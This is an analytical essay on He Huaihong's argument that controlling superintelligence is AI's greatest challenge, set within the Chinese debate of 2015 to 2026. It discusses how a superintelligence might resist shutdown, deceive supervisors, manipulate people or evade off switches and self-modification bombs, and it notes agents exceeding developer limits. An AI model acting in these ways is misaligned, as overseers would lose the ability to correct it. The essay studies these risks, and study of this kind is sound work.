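# He Huaihong's "The Singularity Approaches": Control of Superintelligence as AI's Greatest Challenge

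## The author, the essay and the Chinese debate of 2018

"The Singularity Approaches: Good News or Bad? The Greatest Challenge AI May Bring" (奇点临近：福音还是噩耗——人工智能可能带来的最大挑战) is an essay by the Chinese ethicist He Huaihong, a professor of philosophy at Peking University. It appeared in 2018 in 探索与争鸣 (Exploration and Free Views), a Shanghai journal. He argues that the greatest challenge AI may bring is keeping control of superintelligence, a machine intelligence that exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. He recommends restraint, meaning limits on what developers build AI to do, the means they let it use, or the pace of the work.

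### He Huaihong and bottom-line ethics

He Huaihong was born in 1954, took his doctorate at Renmin University in Beijing and, according to a profile at UBC (the University of British Columbia), leads the ethics group in his department. He turned to technology late in his career. In the 1980s, according to the profile *Huaihong He* from the Berggruen Institute, a research foundation that later made him a fellow, he was mainly a student and translator of Western philosophy. He translated Robert Nozick's case for a minimal state into Chinese and, with others, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. From the 1990s he wrote his own books, including *A Theory of Conscience* and two studies of how Chinese society had distributed rank and office. In November 2015 he was still speaking publicly about the state of Chinese morals, as keynote speaker at the Brookings conference *The Chinese Discourse on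 Moral Decay in the PRC* in Washington. The institute lists "ethics in the hi-tech era" among his interests only for recent years, along with civilization and desire, and war and peace.

He's moral theory goes by the name of bottom-line ethics (底线伦理). It puts a few basic duties, binding on everyone, before any ideal of the good life. He gave the reasoning in an essay of 2012 that came out in English as Brookings' *New Principles* (2015). He starts from the golden rule in its Confucian wording, which forbids doing to others what one would not want done to oneself. He takes the rule to be about equality between oneself and other people, derives from it the directive to treat people as people, and from that derives a very short list: do not kill, do not steal, do not lie, do no sexual violence. Take a Red Guard in 1966 who beats a teacher for the sake of a purer society. One could argue with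 the boy about whether the society he wants is a good one, and the argument might never end. On He's view it doesn't have to. Nothing justifies harming the innocent, and the duty not to do it binds the boy whatever he believes about the future. (The example is close to home. He's English collection, whose contents Brookings (2015) lists, has a chapter on the Red Guard generation and its violence.)

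He Huaihong calls principles of this kind "very limited, very primitive" and thinks a foundation should be like that, because people who agree on little else can still agree on them. He points to the same few prohibitions in every civilization, religion and legal code. A relativist will object that codes differ a good deal over whom one may kill and when. He concedes that the details and forms vary, and claims only that the codes share a common core.

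The 2012 essay is about Chinese society, so any link to superintelligence is an inference from its premises, but two of them suggest one. He Huaihong sees the preservation of the species as a more permanent principle beneath the old Confucian hierarchy, and counts it among those that people have always recognized by intuition. Someone who ranks survival that high has a reason to look hard at a technology that might threaten it. His broadest principle, "the living set guidelines for all things", also makes people responsible for coexistence with the whole natural world. Only people bear this duty, because only humankind has consciousness and reason, and everything else is for them to steward. That division works well enough for rivers and forests, but it has no obvious place for a machine that reasons better than its makers.

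He Huaihong's ethics also already included restraint. In the Brookings essay, he reinterprets the Confucian virtue of ritual as courtesy and self-restraint, which he takes to mean limiting one's desires, "particularly our material desires". But his duties don't include a way of handling risk. "Do not kill" forbids an engineer to kill a neighbour, but it doesn't specify what chance of a disaster decades away the engineer may accept. He needs further argument to settle that.

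### From the intelligence explosion to the control problem

He Huaihong starts from ideas that came to China from Britain and the United States. The oldest dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one such task, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last thing people had to invent, so long as it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Good's condition already raises the problem of control that concerns He Huaihong.

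Whether such a loop explodes depends on how hard each round is. Riley Harris, summarizing a later critique by the philosopher David Thorstad, explains that after one round of self-improvement a system is better equipped for the next. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the rounds take 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years. That sum never exceeds two, so any number of improvements fits into two years. If instead the easy improvements come first and each new one takes twice as long as the last, three rounds take seven years and the fourth takes another eight. The machine still improves, but more and more slowly. Much of the dispute over the singularity is about which of these cases is closer to the truth, and definitions alone can't settle it.

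The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it marks a point at which a function breaks down, as the first of those sums does at the two-year mark. In the AI debate it is the supposed point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and nobody can foresee what follows. The American science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized this use in 1993. He expected the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, and the end of the human era soon afterwards.

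Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, adopted the term but replaced its pessimism with optimism. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil based the forecast on a "law of accelerating returns": more advanced societies progress faster, so progress compounds, and the twenty-first century should bring roughly a thousand times the progress of the twentieth. According to Science Musings' *The end is near?* (2005), Kurzweil promised that one computer would be smarter than all human brains together, technology would end ageing and natural death, and invisible machines would keep the body in repair. The Blog of the APA's *At the Cusp of a New Epoch* (2024) recalls that Kurzweil also predicted people would merge with the machines, and that the public of 2005 was mostly indifferent. Such a merger would complicate He's question about control, because if people and machines became one, it would be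 hard to say who was controlling whom.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the term "control problem", the question of how people could keep a more intelligent machine from acting against them. Some solutions limit what the machine can do. Others, known as value alignment, give it goals that agree with human values, so that its abilities do less harm even when no one can check them. The control problem differs from ordinary engineering safety, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already discussed the two in separate sections of *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, one on keeping AI safe as it approaches human intelligence and the other on ensuring that machines that have surpassed it use their intelligence for good.

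Chinese readers knew Kurzweil's book as 奇点临近, "the singularity approaches", and the cover of the 2011 Chinese edition gave 2045 as the year when computers would surpass people. He Huaihong kept those four characters and added a question with two alternatives, 福音 and 噩耗, which are stronger than "good" and "bad". 福音 means both the Christian gospel and good tidings, which suits a book that promises an end to natural death. 噩耗 means grievous news, usually of a death. The title thus keeps Kurzweil's forecast but treats his promise as one of two possibilities. The subtitle is also hedged, describing this as the greatest challenge AI *may* (可能) bring.

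Readers in 2018 would already have met the idea of a choice between extremes. In *霍金最新演讲* ("Hawking's Latest Talk"), given by video to a technology conference in Beijing in April 2017, the physicist Stephen Hawking (2017) said that powerful AI would be "either the best thing, or the worst, ever to happen to humanity", and that nobody yet knew which. There is no sign that He borrowed from Hawking.

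### The singularity in China, 2015 to 2018

The Chinese debate had been running for some years and had begun badly, with a long popular article on the road to superintelligence. Tim Urban, an American blogger with a degree in political science, posted it in January 2015. A Chinese translation appeared in February and spread widely on the messaging service WeChat, under a title to the effect that AI was reaching the singularity. Urban ended the article by comparing the creation of a superintelligent machine to the arrival of an all-powerful god on earth, and wondered whether that god would be kind.

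This annoyed people who worked in the field. William Wang, an AI researcher then at Carnegie Mellon University, responded in June with *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory") (Wang, 2015), whose subtitle asks whether the theory is science or junk science. Wang objected to the article's scientific fantasies, its hand-drawn charts with no source or real data, and its vocabulary, which seemed designed to frighten. Readers were asking whether there was nothing left to do but wait for death. Wang proposed asking instead what connection singularity theory has with actual AI research, what Kurzweil's purpose is in promoting it, and how far AI has really progressed.

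These are fair questions, and anyone who builds an argument on the singularity, including He Huaihong, should answer the first. The lack of data is a strong objection to Urban's charts but a weaker one to the control problem, because someone can think the date of superintelligence is unknowable and still want to know what people would do if it arrived. It also matters little whether the person who popularized an idea was qualified to do so.

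In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that many had thought too dependent on intuition for machines. Two of China's best-known players, Nie Weiping and Ke Jie, had predicted an easy win for Lee, and Lee had said that losing even one game would count as a failure. *奇点降临* (2016) ("The Singularity Arrives"), an article in a Chinese science journal, reported these details and complained about the craze for the word "singularity", but went further than most of the enthusiasts. Its writer argued that scientists were relaxed because they took the singularity to mean machines overtaking people at everything, which looked remote. The writer defined the true singularity as the moment when a program can produce a program more powerful than itself, and claimed that deep learning (the training of many-layered networks,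 the method behind AlphaGo) had come close to that point or passed it.

The definition is sound and roughly matches Good's, but its application to AlphaGo is doubtful. AlphaGo improved by adjusting the strengths of the connections in its network, using a fixed procedure written by its engineers. The article itself acknowledges that the basic learning mechanism had changed little. Good's argument requires a program that designs its successor, whereas AlphaGo only got better at Go through practice.

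AlphaGo's next victory, by three games to nil over Ke Jie in May 2017, set off worries about human dignity. The Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao brought together two humanities scholars and two natural scientists to debate the issue, and the record is in 文汇讲堂's *人工智能* (2017). Yu Hai, one of the humanities scholars, placed the defeat in a series of older humiliations: Copernicus had moved the earth from the centre of the universe, Marx had explained history by the need for food and shelter rather than by free will, and Freud had traced conduct to desire. Yu still thought that what AI could do was quite limited. Wei Hui, one of the scientists, said that people had badly underestimated the complexity of human intelligence until they tried to simulate it. This worry about dignity differs from He Huaihong's worry about safety, since a species can lose its pride and remain safe, as humans did after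 Copernicus.

In July 2017 the State Council issued a plan for a new generation of AI, with three steps meant to bring Chinese theory, technology and applications to a world-leading level by 2030. Anyone urging restraint in 2018 was therefore addressing a country that had just set a date for reaching the front of the field. The word "ethics" appears in the plan about fifteen times, and its drafters treated laws and ethical norms as safeguards for the strategy. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, counted 107 investments in Chinese AI projects in the first three quarters of 2017, worth about 20 billion yuan, nearly 50% more than in all of 2016. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, published in English in November 2018, is Tan's (2018) lecture to the standing committee of the national legislature about AI's development and its effects on society.

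From late 2017, the Berggruen Institute's China centre ran dialogues and workshops for Chinese philosophers and AI scientists. *Intelligence and Wisdom*, the institute's announcement of the resulting book, lists the questions both groups were asked: what the core of human nature is and whether it is changing; which ethical framework, if any, should regulate relations between people and machines; and which values machines should learn, if they are to learn human values. The last question is the problem of value alignment, and the words "if any" in the second allowed for the answer that no framework was needed. At least one other Chinese philosopher besides He Huaihong studied superintelligence seriously. Zhao Tingyang, whose essay the newsletter ChinAI summarized for English readers, regarded it as a threat to human existence.

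Most of the discussion was about nearer-term problems. The institute's report on one workshop, *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers*, held at its Peking University centre with sixteen speakers, mentions biased algorithms, cyberattacks and the prospect that a few great powers would dominate the field. The scientists there considered rules for digital ethics the most urgent task, and the report treats it as settled that AI cannot threaten human existence "for now". He Huaihong could have accepted that judgment without changing his thesis, since his argument concerns machines that did not yet exist, but he considered control of superintelligence more important than these nearer problems.

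## Why He thinks control is the greatest challenge

He Huaihong's subtitle calls control of superintelligence the greatest (最大) of the challenges AI may bring. To support that claim, he has to show both that a more intelligent machine might escape control and that this danger outranks unemployment, biased algorithms and the other troubles that occupied most of the discussion in 2018. One can reconstruct the case in five premises, not in his wording, starting from his thesis and his earlier ethics and taking the middle steps from Bostrom.

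1. Developers may one day build a superintelligence.
2. Such a machine would have enough power to resist people who tried to stop or correct it.
3. It might use that power against people, because nothing guarantees that its goals would agree with theirs.
4. People who lost control of it could not get control back.
5. A permanent loss of control would be worse than any other harm AI may bring.

Conclusion: keeping control of superintelligence is the greatest challenge AI may bring.

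He claims only that the machine may come and might act against people, so his conclusion can't be firmer than that, which fits the "may" in the subtitle. Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, had attacked several of these steps four years earlier in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*. Davis was criticizing Bostrom's book, but most of his objections apply to anyone who reasons this way.

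### Whether superintelligence will come

He Huaihong's thesis requires much less confidence that superintelligence is coming than the word "approaches" in his title, which is Kurzweil's, suggests. Davis remarks that Bostrom gives neither a date nor a probability, though the tone of his book suggests at least even odds. Someone who put the chance at one in twenty could still think control the greatest challenge if the loss would be large enough, although a chance of one in a trillion would hardly be a challenge.

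Bostrom models the growth of machine intelligence with differential equations in which the rate of growth equals the design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. If the machine does its own design work, so that effort rises in step with its intelligence, and the difficulty stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Davis's first objection is that this treats intelligence as a quantity with a single value and practically no ceiling. Processing speed and memory are quantities of that sort, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence, and nobody has a useful measure of intelligence across animals.

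Bostrom also argues that the village idiot and Einstein are close together on the scale of intelligence, with the mouse far below both, so AI should advance quickly from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. Davis accepts these distances but doesn't think the conclusion follows, because the abilities that made Einstein exceptional are rare, so researchers know less about them than about the abilities everyone shares.

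He Huaihong's argument loses little if he gives up the single scale. A machine could overtake the best people in one field after another, without an explosion, and the problem of control would still arise. A slow arrival would leave more time to prepare, so Davis's point mainly makes the problem less urgent.

By 2026 developers were using AI to write code and to help with research on the next models. This is a partial version of Good's loop, since people still direct the work, and it gives some support to the premise that superintelligence may come. But it does not settle whether later improvements will be harder to find, which was Thorstad's question about the idea of an explosion.

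### From intelligence to power

Bostrom argues that a comparatively small gain in brain size and complexity gave people spectacular power over the physical world, so a further gain in machines should give them more. Davis points out that the much larger gain before humans appeared brought no such power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to stand to people as people stand to mice, but Davis asks whether the relation might instead be "like the relation of an elephant to a mouse", since an elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't control the mouse's life.

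This is a good reply to anyone who infers power from brain size. It has less force against superintelligence as Bostrom and He Huaihong understand it, because a machine that exceeds the best human minds in practically every field also exceeds them at planning, writing software and persuading people. If very large computers turn out to resemble elephants, they aren't superintelligent, and the doubt is about whether superintelligence will come.

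Davis also denies that great intelligence brings near-omnipotence. In Bostrom's scenarios, the machine soon develops technology and skills of manipulation beyond anything known, and outwits eight billion people who don't want to be enslaved. Davis finds this unfounded, and everyday experience supports him, since many brilliant people have had very little power and intelligence doesn't speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete. But He Huaihong could accept all of this, because a machine can escape control just by preventing certain people from switching it off or correcting it. Those people might be few, badly informed, or dependent on the machine for their electricity.

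Speed also matters for control, because supervisors have to respond in time. A machine that thought a thousand times as fast as they did would get nearly three years of thinking out of each of their days, and they couldn't count on it to wait for them. Davis says that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine can do everything that one ten times as fast can, given ten times as long. That is true of a long calculation, but supervisors may not get the extra time.

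Davis's practical answer is an off switch. Engineers would build a device into the robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal. Since people build the robot, they can keep the details of the device from it. Davis would also leave the power grid and nuclear weapons to conventional programs whose behaviour engineers understand very well.

These sensible precautions might be enough for a robot with one body, but software is harder to confine because the same program can run on many computers. A grenade inside one computer wouldn't destroy a copy elsewhere. A switch also works only if somebody is willing to use it. If a city's hospitals depended on the machine, people would die if it were turned off, even if the machine didn't resist.

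Davis concedes that the switch may not be enough, since something can always go wrong, or a foolish or malicious person might build a superintelligence that has no moral sense and controls its own switch. Davis therefore has no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence. But he rejects Bostrom's claim that people must accept near-omnipotent machines as part of their future and can only try to make them moral. On this point Davis is closer to He Huaihong, who recommends restraint, than to Bostrom. Davis added in 2014 that such rules need not affect any research in the foreseeable future, but by 2026 they would have stopped a great deal of it.

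### Danger without malice

A machine with the power to resist people might never use it. The simplest reason to expect that it would is that it had become conscious and formed a will of its own. *Superintelligence development* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, argues roughly this. It describes superintelligence as a life-like entity that would develop autonomous consciousness. People would be unable to understand many of its thoughts and actions, which would make them harder to control.

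Bostrom's argument doesn't need any of that. In Davis's retelling, somebody instructs a machine to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them, then exhausts the resources of the universe rechecking the count. The machine bears nobody ill will, but its instructions put no limit on the means, so it keeps using resources to become slightly more certain of the number. The China Daily commentary similarly warns that the machine's abilities could magnify even minor deviations from human values, and that warning holds whether or not the machine is conscious.

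The American sceptic Michael Shermer thinks the paperclip story tacitly assumes that the machine has a will. If a computer "wants" to turn the world into paperclips, he argues, it must have emotions, and he quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who says that people would also punish a machine with wants for behaving badly. But "wanting" in this sense need not involve emotion. AlphaGo chose moves that raised its chance of winning, and it beat Ke Jie without, as far as anyone knows, caring about the result. Punishment works only if the authorities can still reach the offender, so Chorost's answer assumes that people could still control the machine, which is the point in dispute.

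He Huaihong has reason to prefer an account of superintelligence that doesn't require consciousness. In his 2012 essay, he argued that people are the stewards of everything else because only they have both consciousness and reason. The paperclip machine reasons about means better than any person but may not be conscious. If such a machine is possible, people can take up the question of control before philosophers settle whether machines can be conscious.

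Bostrom thinks it would be extremely hard to teach a superintelligence right from wrong, because a programmer must finally express every moral term in operations on a computer's memory. Davis replies that the same is true of vision, which Bostrom assumes engineers will solve. Davis considers understanding ordinary human ethics one of the easier problems in AI. He thinks a superintelligence would have to solve it anyway, since a machine that came across as completely amoral would be bad at manipulating people. He proposes choosing a number of admirable people who are now dead, so that the machine can't manipulate their preferences, and instructing it to do nothing that they would mostly have seriously disapproved of. This rule only has to keep the machine from exterminating or enslaving people, not guide its everyday decisions.

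Davis's view is surprisingly close to He Huaihong's bottom-line ethics. Davis wants a minimum that nearly everyone accepts, and mistrusts a machine that looks for a higher morality, because it might conclude that people are vermin and replace them with a worthier species. He Huaihong's Red Guard makes the same mistake as that machine. The philosopher Wang Tian'en, whose argument 侯 (2022) summarizes in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, holds that people already find it hard to say which values they themselves should have, and harder to say which ones to give a machine. This familiar difficulty is smaller for He Huaihong than for many others, because he asks only for "do not kill" and a few rules like it, and so can leave most questions about values unsettled.

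The remaining question is whether a machine that knows a moral rule will obey it. Davis finds it hard to see the technical difficulty. He thinks that if the machine can understand human morality, engineers should be able to get it to follow that morality. But his own example of the skilled manipulator counts against him, because the manipulator understands what people consider moral and uses that knowledge to deceive them. This seems to be the best reply available to He Huaihong, and it doesn't require morality to be obscure or the machine to be all-powerful.

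By 2026, AI agents had sometimes acted outside the limits their developers set. This supports the premise that machines may not act as people intend, and it counts against Davis's confidence that limits are easy to build. But these agents were far from superintelligent, so their behavior is no evidence that people who lose control can't regain it.

### Why this danger comes first

Like He Huaihong, Zhao Tingyang ranked a distant danger above the near ones, and he did so in the same year, according to 侯. Zhao's near dangers are driverless cars that must choose between a passenger and a pedestrian, unemployment, people no longer needing one another, and armies acquiring AI weapons. Zhao worries that unemployment would take away meaning as well as wages, because people who wanted to work would have nothing to do. The distant danger is a superintelligence that can invent language and reflect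 on its own system as a whole. Zhao calls this danger fatal because humanity would lose its place in the world.

He Huaihong's ranking of control as the greatest challenge could rest on the size of the loss, its irreversibility, or humanity's fall from its ruling position. Size, the most obvious of these, would explain why control ranks above unemployment, because bottom-line ethics starts from the duty not to kill, and so the death of everyone would outrank the loss of any number of jobs. But it would not explain why control ranks above AI weapons, which are a nearer danger and could also kill on a vast scale.

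Losing the ruling position is harder to weigh. People might still live comfortably, as a well-kept dog does, and an ethics concerned only with survival would give little reason to object. He Huaihong's ethics also makes people responsible for coexistence with the rest of nature, and they can't carry out that responsibility if a machine makes all the important decisions.

The strongest reason for his view is that losing control would be irreversible. A government that handles unemployment badly can change its policy, and any survivors of a war fought with AI weapons could ban those weapons. But people would have to keep control of a superintelligence without a single failure. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of losing control is 1% each year and that nobody can ever regain it. The chance that people are still in control after a century is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. Losing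 control would also leave people unable to correct whatever the machine did to their work, their laws or their safety.

The benefits also depend on control. According to Davis, Bostrom expects a well-behaved superintelligence to nearly eliminate the danger from asteroids, volcanoes and natural pandemics, and to end war by ruling as an autocrat. Davis doubts both these benefits and the catastrophe because both require a nearly all-powerful machine. Anyone who believes the good news in He Huaihong's title because they expect such benefits therefore has to take the bad news seriously too.

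Davis's doubts about power also apply here. A machine that made mistakes, wore out or needed people to repair it might lose control again, and humanity's loss of control would then resemble other disasters from which societies recover. Shermer adds that apocalyptic predictions have all failed so far and that gradual progress leaves plenty of time to build in fail-safe systems. The failed predictions are weak evidence, because nobody would have survived to record one that came true. The claim about time is stronger, but it depends on progress staying gradual, and it might not once AI does much of the work of improving AI.

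Faster AI progress makes the danger more pressing but the loss no worse, so measuring what models can do cannot by itself confirm He Huaihong's view that control is the greatest challenge. He also has to judge how much present harm people should tolerate to guard against a remote one. Bottom-line ethics gives him a reason to put survival first, but if he applied that priority to every conceivable threat, however improbable, a government could never spend anything on the unemployed.

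## The restraint He proposes, and whether it could work

He Huaihong's ethics has more to offer on limiting a machine's means than on other kinds of restraint. Such a rule would forbid certain acts whatever the machine's goal, like the Red Guard's duty not to beat his teacher. The machine's makers therefore wouldn't first have to settle what goals it should have.

### From duties to limits

Three of his four basic prohibitions carry over to machines fairly easily, though the rules given here are reconstructed from his ethics and are not his own wording. "Do not kill" becomes a rule against using force on people. "Do not steal" becomes a rule against taking money, computing power or access that nobody has granted the machine, and "do not lie" becomes a rule against deceiving its supervisors. The rule against force matters most for control, because a machine equipped to kill soldiers already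 has the means to resist people trying to switch it off.

Developers can enforce such rules by withholding the means, so that the machine has no weapon to fire and no bank account to draw on, or by training the machine to refuse. Withholding the means works even if the machine has bad goals. Training it to refuse already involves some value alignment, and fails if the machine understands the rule and disobeys it. Unfortunately, the rule against lying depends almost entirely on training, since any machine that can report to its supervisors can report falsely.

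These limits are easiest to apply at the design stage, since a developer who never connects a machine to a weapon needn't predict what it would do with one. But a buyer can connect the two later. The philosopher Duan Weiwen, whose 2017 paper He Huaihong summarizes, separates responsibility for designing an artificial agent from responsibility for controlling it. A limit on means would have to bind both the designer and the operator, which in practice requires a government.

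Du Yanyong had made a broader proposal in 2016, which Hou's survey also describes. Du wanted to build ethics into AI products, limit the range of their uses, and limit their level of intelligence, on the grounds that AI carries unpredictable risks even if it never surpasses people. The limit on intelligence addresses He Huaihong's worry most directly, because his problem of control wouldn't arise without superintelligence, but it is much harder to define than a ban on weapons.

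Starting with values looks worse than starting with a restriction such as keeping the machine away from missiles, which people can agree on without the machine's help. Wang Tian'en thinks a future superintelligence could help people decide which values to give a machine, but people would then have to trust the machine before they had settled the values meant to make it trustworthy.

### One weapon, two rules

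Suppose an army builds a system that watches a border road from drones and can fire on vehicles, and gives it the goal of keeping deaths as low as possible. The system detects a truck with two people inside. If the truck carries a rocket, the rocket will kill twenty people in a nearby town, and if not, the truck is harmless. Firing would kill two people, while the expected deaths from holding fire are twenty times the probability of a rocket, so the system fires whenever that probability is above 10%. It would therefore be pursuing its goal correctly if it destroyed a truck that it estimates is 85% likely to be harmless.

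The army could fix the goal by giving extra weight to the deaths of innocent people. Somebody would then have to choose the weight, and the result would still depend on the machine's estimate of the probability, which nobody could check in the few seconds available. A rule about means would forbid the machine to use force against people at all. Engineers can comply by leaving out the link between the system and the weapon, and an inspector can look for that link before the army deploys the system. The drawback is that twenty people die if the truck does carry a rocket and no soldier acts in time.

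Bottom-line ethics doesn't fully justify He Huaihong's ban on all force by machines. It forbids harming the innocent, and two people driving a rocket towards a town aren't innocent. The ban is stricter than the rule most countries apply to their soldiers, so it needs the further argument about control. Soldiers can also turn on their commanders, but a machine that did so, unlike a soldier, could be copied ten thousand times overnight.

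A Confucian alternative from the philosopher JeeLoo Liu, in a paper that 侯 describes, gives a different result. Liu would have a robot fulfil its assigned role first, and only then avoid treating people in the ways they would most object to when other options exist. The second rule is drawn from the same negative golden rule that He Huaihong starts from. The order matters a great deal for a border weapon, which arguably fulfils its role by firing. Fang Xudong objects that keeping AI from acting self-righteously, as Liu wants, would require holding its intelligence so low that it was no longer AI, only a machine. He Huaihong could reply that he wants a border weapon to be only a machine.

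The harder case is a system that only recommends targets. By 2026 armies were using AI in targeting, and a rule about who fires the weapon would not cover much of that use. An officer who has to approve 600 recommendations in a ten-hour shift has one minute for each, and adds little beyond formal approval. A serious non-violence rule would have to cover the choice of targets too, which would conflict with what armies already do. Chinese official language is looser. *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026) summarizes a 2019 report on AI's ethical risks that calls for developers to avoid any harmful use of AI for weapons, but a general could easily describe the border system as protective.

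### Zhao's bomb and Zeng's delay

Zhao Tingyang's 2018 essay sets three safety conditions for superintelligence, which Ding lists for English readers in *The Bostrom of China?*. People would need practically boundless energy, for instance from very efficient solar power, so that they and the machines didn't compete for it. Engineers would build a kind of bomb into AI systems to destroy any that tried to modify their own programming. And the world would need a new politics, which Zhao calls "all-under-heaven" (天下, *tianxia*).

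Abundant energy removes one motive for conflict, but probably not the most worrying one. Bostrom's paperclip machine, for example, would still have a reason to stop people from interrupting it.

The bomb is cleverer than Davis's off switch because it doesn't wait for a person to notice trouble and send a signal. It limits means, in line with He Huaihong's ethics, and targets the step that drives an intelligence explosion. But a machine could leave its own program alone and write a new one without the bomb, which is how Good imagined the process. Engineers also change AI systems constantly, so the device would have to distinguish authorized updates from forbidden ones, and a persuasive machine might get somebody to authorize the wrong update. The bomb also wouldn't protect against a machine that was dangerous from the start.

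The political condition at least addresses the right obstacle, since no country can restrain the others by restraining itself. But governments that can't agree to limit one technology are unlikely to agree on a new world order first. He Huaihong's ethics requires less agreement, because rival states can keep their different ideas of a good society and still accept a few prohibitions.

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues that safety should come before speed in building superintelligence. He made the argument in an interview with a People's Daily commentator, which China Daily excerpted in February 2026 under the title "Better slow than sorry". Some months earlier, an open letter supported by some of AI's pioneers had called for a temporary "prohibition" on developing superintelligence.

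Delay suits He Huaihong's argument because, if a loss of control would be permanent, reaching superintelligence a decade late would do little harm by comparison. But a delay needs a condition for ending it, and Zeng and He Huaihong might disagree about that condition. Zeng's slides in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* state that aligning AI with human values is not enough, and that human values must also adapt to a society shared with machines. Zeng adds that people change much more slowly than an AI that can evolve by itself. This difference in speed is a good reason to slow AI down, but the call for human values to adapt fits less well with bottom-line ethics, whose few prohibitions are supposed to stay fixed.

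### Rivals

The obvious objection to such restraint is that a state or firm that holds back will lose to one that doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing ahead alone brings a state a benefit of 10, but also a probability *p* of a loss of control that would do it 100 in harm. Racing is then worthwhile if *p* is below 10%, so two governments with identical interests could act in opposite ways because one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%. If a rival is going to race anyway, restraint also achieves less, since the danger exists whatever the first state does.

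This makes the proposals in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) more useful than they may look. Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues that both countries have a strong interest in cooperating on AI safety despite their competition, and suggests joint risk assessment, coordination against malicious users of AI, and more academic exchange. Joint assessment could bring the two estimates of *p* closer together. But it wouldn't show either side that the other was keeping its promises, and an army can reconnect software to a weapon far faster than it can build a missile silo.

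Meanwhile, military planners are thinking about much more capable machines. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* is a translation of an article about war in the age of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The article is by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu was chief designer of the Chinese army's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

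Chinese officials also talk about controlling AI. According to Di Toro, the Ethical Norms of 2021 require that AI be controllable and make humans "the ultimately responsible entities", and a foreign ministry paper of 2022 urges governments to attend to "worst-case scenarios". Xi Jinping has since called for measures against loss of control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, finds that China has begun to speak more concretely about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. It points to the launch in February 2025 of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. The association is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks, according to *AI Safety in China #19*. Nobody has shown that He Huaihong influenced these official statements or the association's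 creation.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against taking such language as agreement with Western worries. The word 安全 can mean either safety or security, so a company that pledges 人工智能安全 may mean protection from hackers rather than from a machine that escapes control. The legal record also supports some caution. China's revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, and new guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. Emergency procedures are also a poor substitute for restraint if people can't recover from the emergency.

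### The usefulness of general systems

Keeping each machine to a narrow task would make it easier to control, since a program that only reads X-rays can't plan to seize power. But general-purpose models were the norm by 2026, for good reasons. A hospital, for example, would rather have one system that reads scans, drafts letters and arranges appointments than buy and maintain three.

Specialization has some commercial support. The scholar Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, contrasts an American quest for the singularity, which he likens to a search for divine enlightenment, with a Chinese preference for specialized systems that bring practical returns. But this preference is based on profit, so firms that hold it will stop specializing when general systems pay better. Not all Chinese experts share it, either. In an interview summarized in CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*,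 the AI scientist Song-Chun Zhu urges China to explore several routes to general-purpose AI at once.

A more realistic restraint would let the hospital use a general model but give it access only to scans, letters and the calendar. This keeps most of the usefulness but gives up the stronger protection, because the model still has all its other abilities. The hospital has to hope that nobody widens the model's access and that the model can't widen it itself.

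Chen Xiaoping, who chairs the AI ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, objects more generally to holding back. In a 2019 article that Hou summarizes, Chen argued that new industries always cause problems, that only further development of the technology and the industry resolves them, and that slowing an industry merely postpones the solution. This is often right for misused data or an unreliable product. But it depends on people still being able to make the next improvement, and He Huaihong doubts that they will be.

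### Knowing when a limit has been passed

A limit on intelligence needs a measure, and as Davis complained, nobody has a good one. Regulators could instead limit the computing power or data used to build a model. But Zhu's favoured routes include modelling human cognition and learning from "small data", and if one of them succeeded, a very capable machine might stay under such a limit.

Testing what a model can do is more direct, but the result comes late. A rule might forbid any system that can complete alone a project that takes a skilled person seven days. If each new model doubles the length of project it can manage, a model that manages four days passes the test, but its successor manages eight, and the developer discovers this only after building it. To prevent this, the rule would have to stop the developer at four days, which means banning a machine that is within the limit because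 of what the next one would probably do. Firms will object, with some justification, whenever the forecast is uncertain.

Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, propose a procedure instead of a single fixed limit. They argue that not everything possible in AI should be done, and recommend assessment before decisions, governance that changes with the technology, and review at each stage. *中國人工智能立法* (2026) ("China's AI Legislation"), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, objects to early, strict and comprehensive regulation because such regulation ignores differences in AI's stage, ability and setting. These positions are compatible up to a point, since a reviewer could treat a translation program lightly and a system that helps design its own successor severely. But stage-by-stage review works only while people can still reverse the previous stage, so the decisive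 review of superintelligence has to come before it is built.

This difficulty affects a ban on machine violence least, because inspectors can examine weapons instead of measuring the intelligence behind them. But they would miss a machine that caused harm without weapons, for example by shutting down a city's electricity, unless the ban also covered control of the grid.

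## Where other Chinese thinkers agree and disagree

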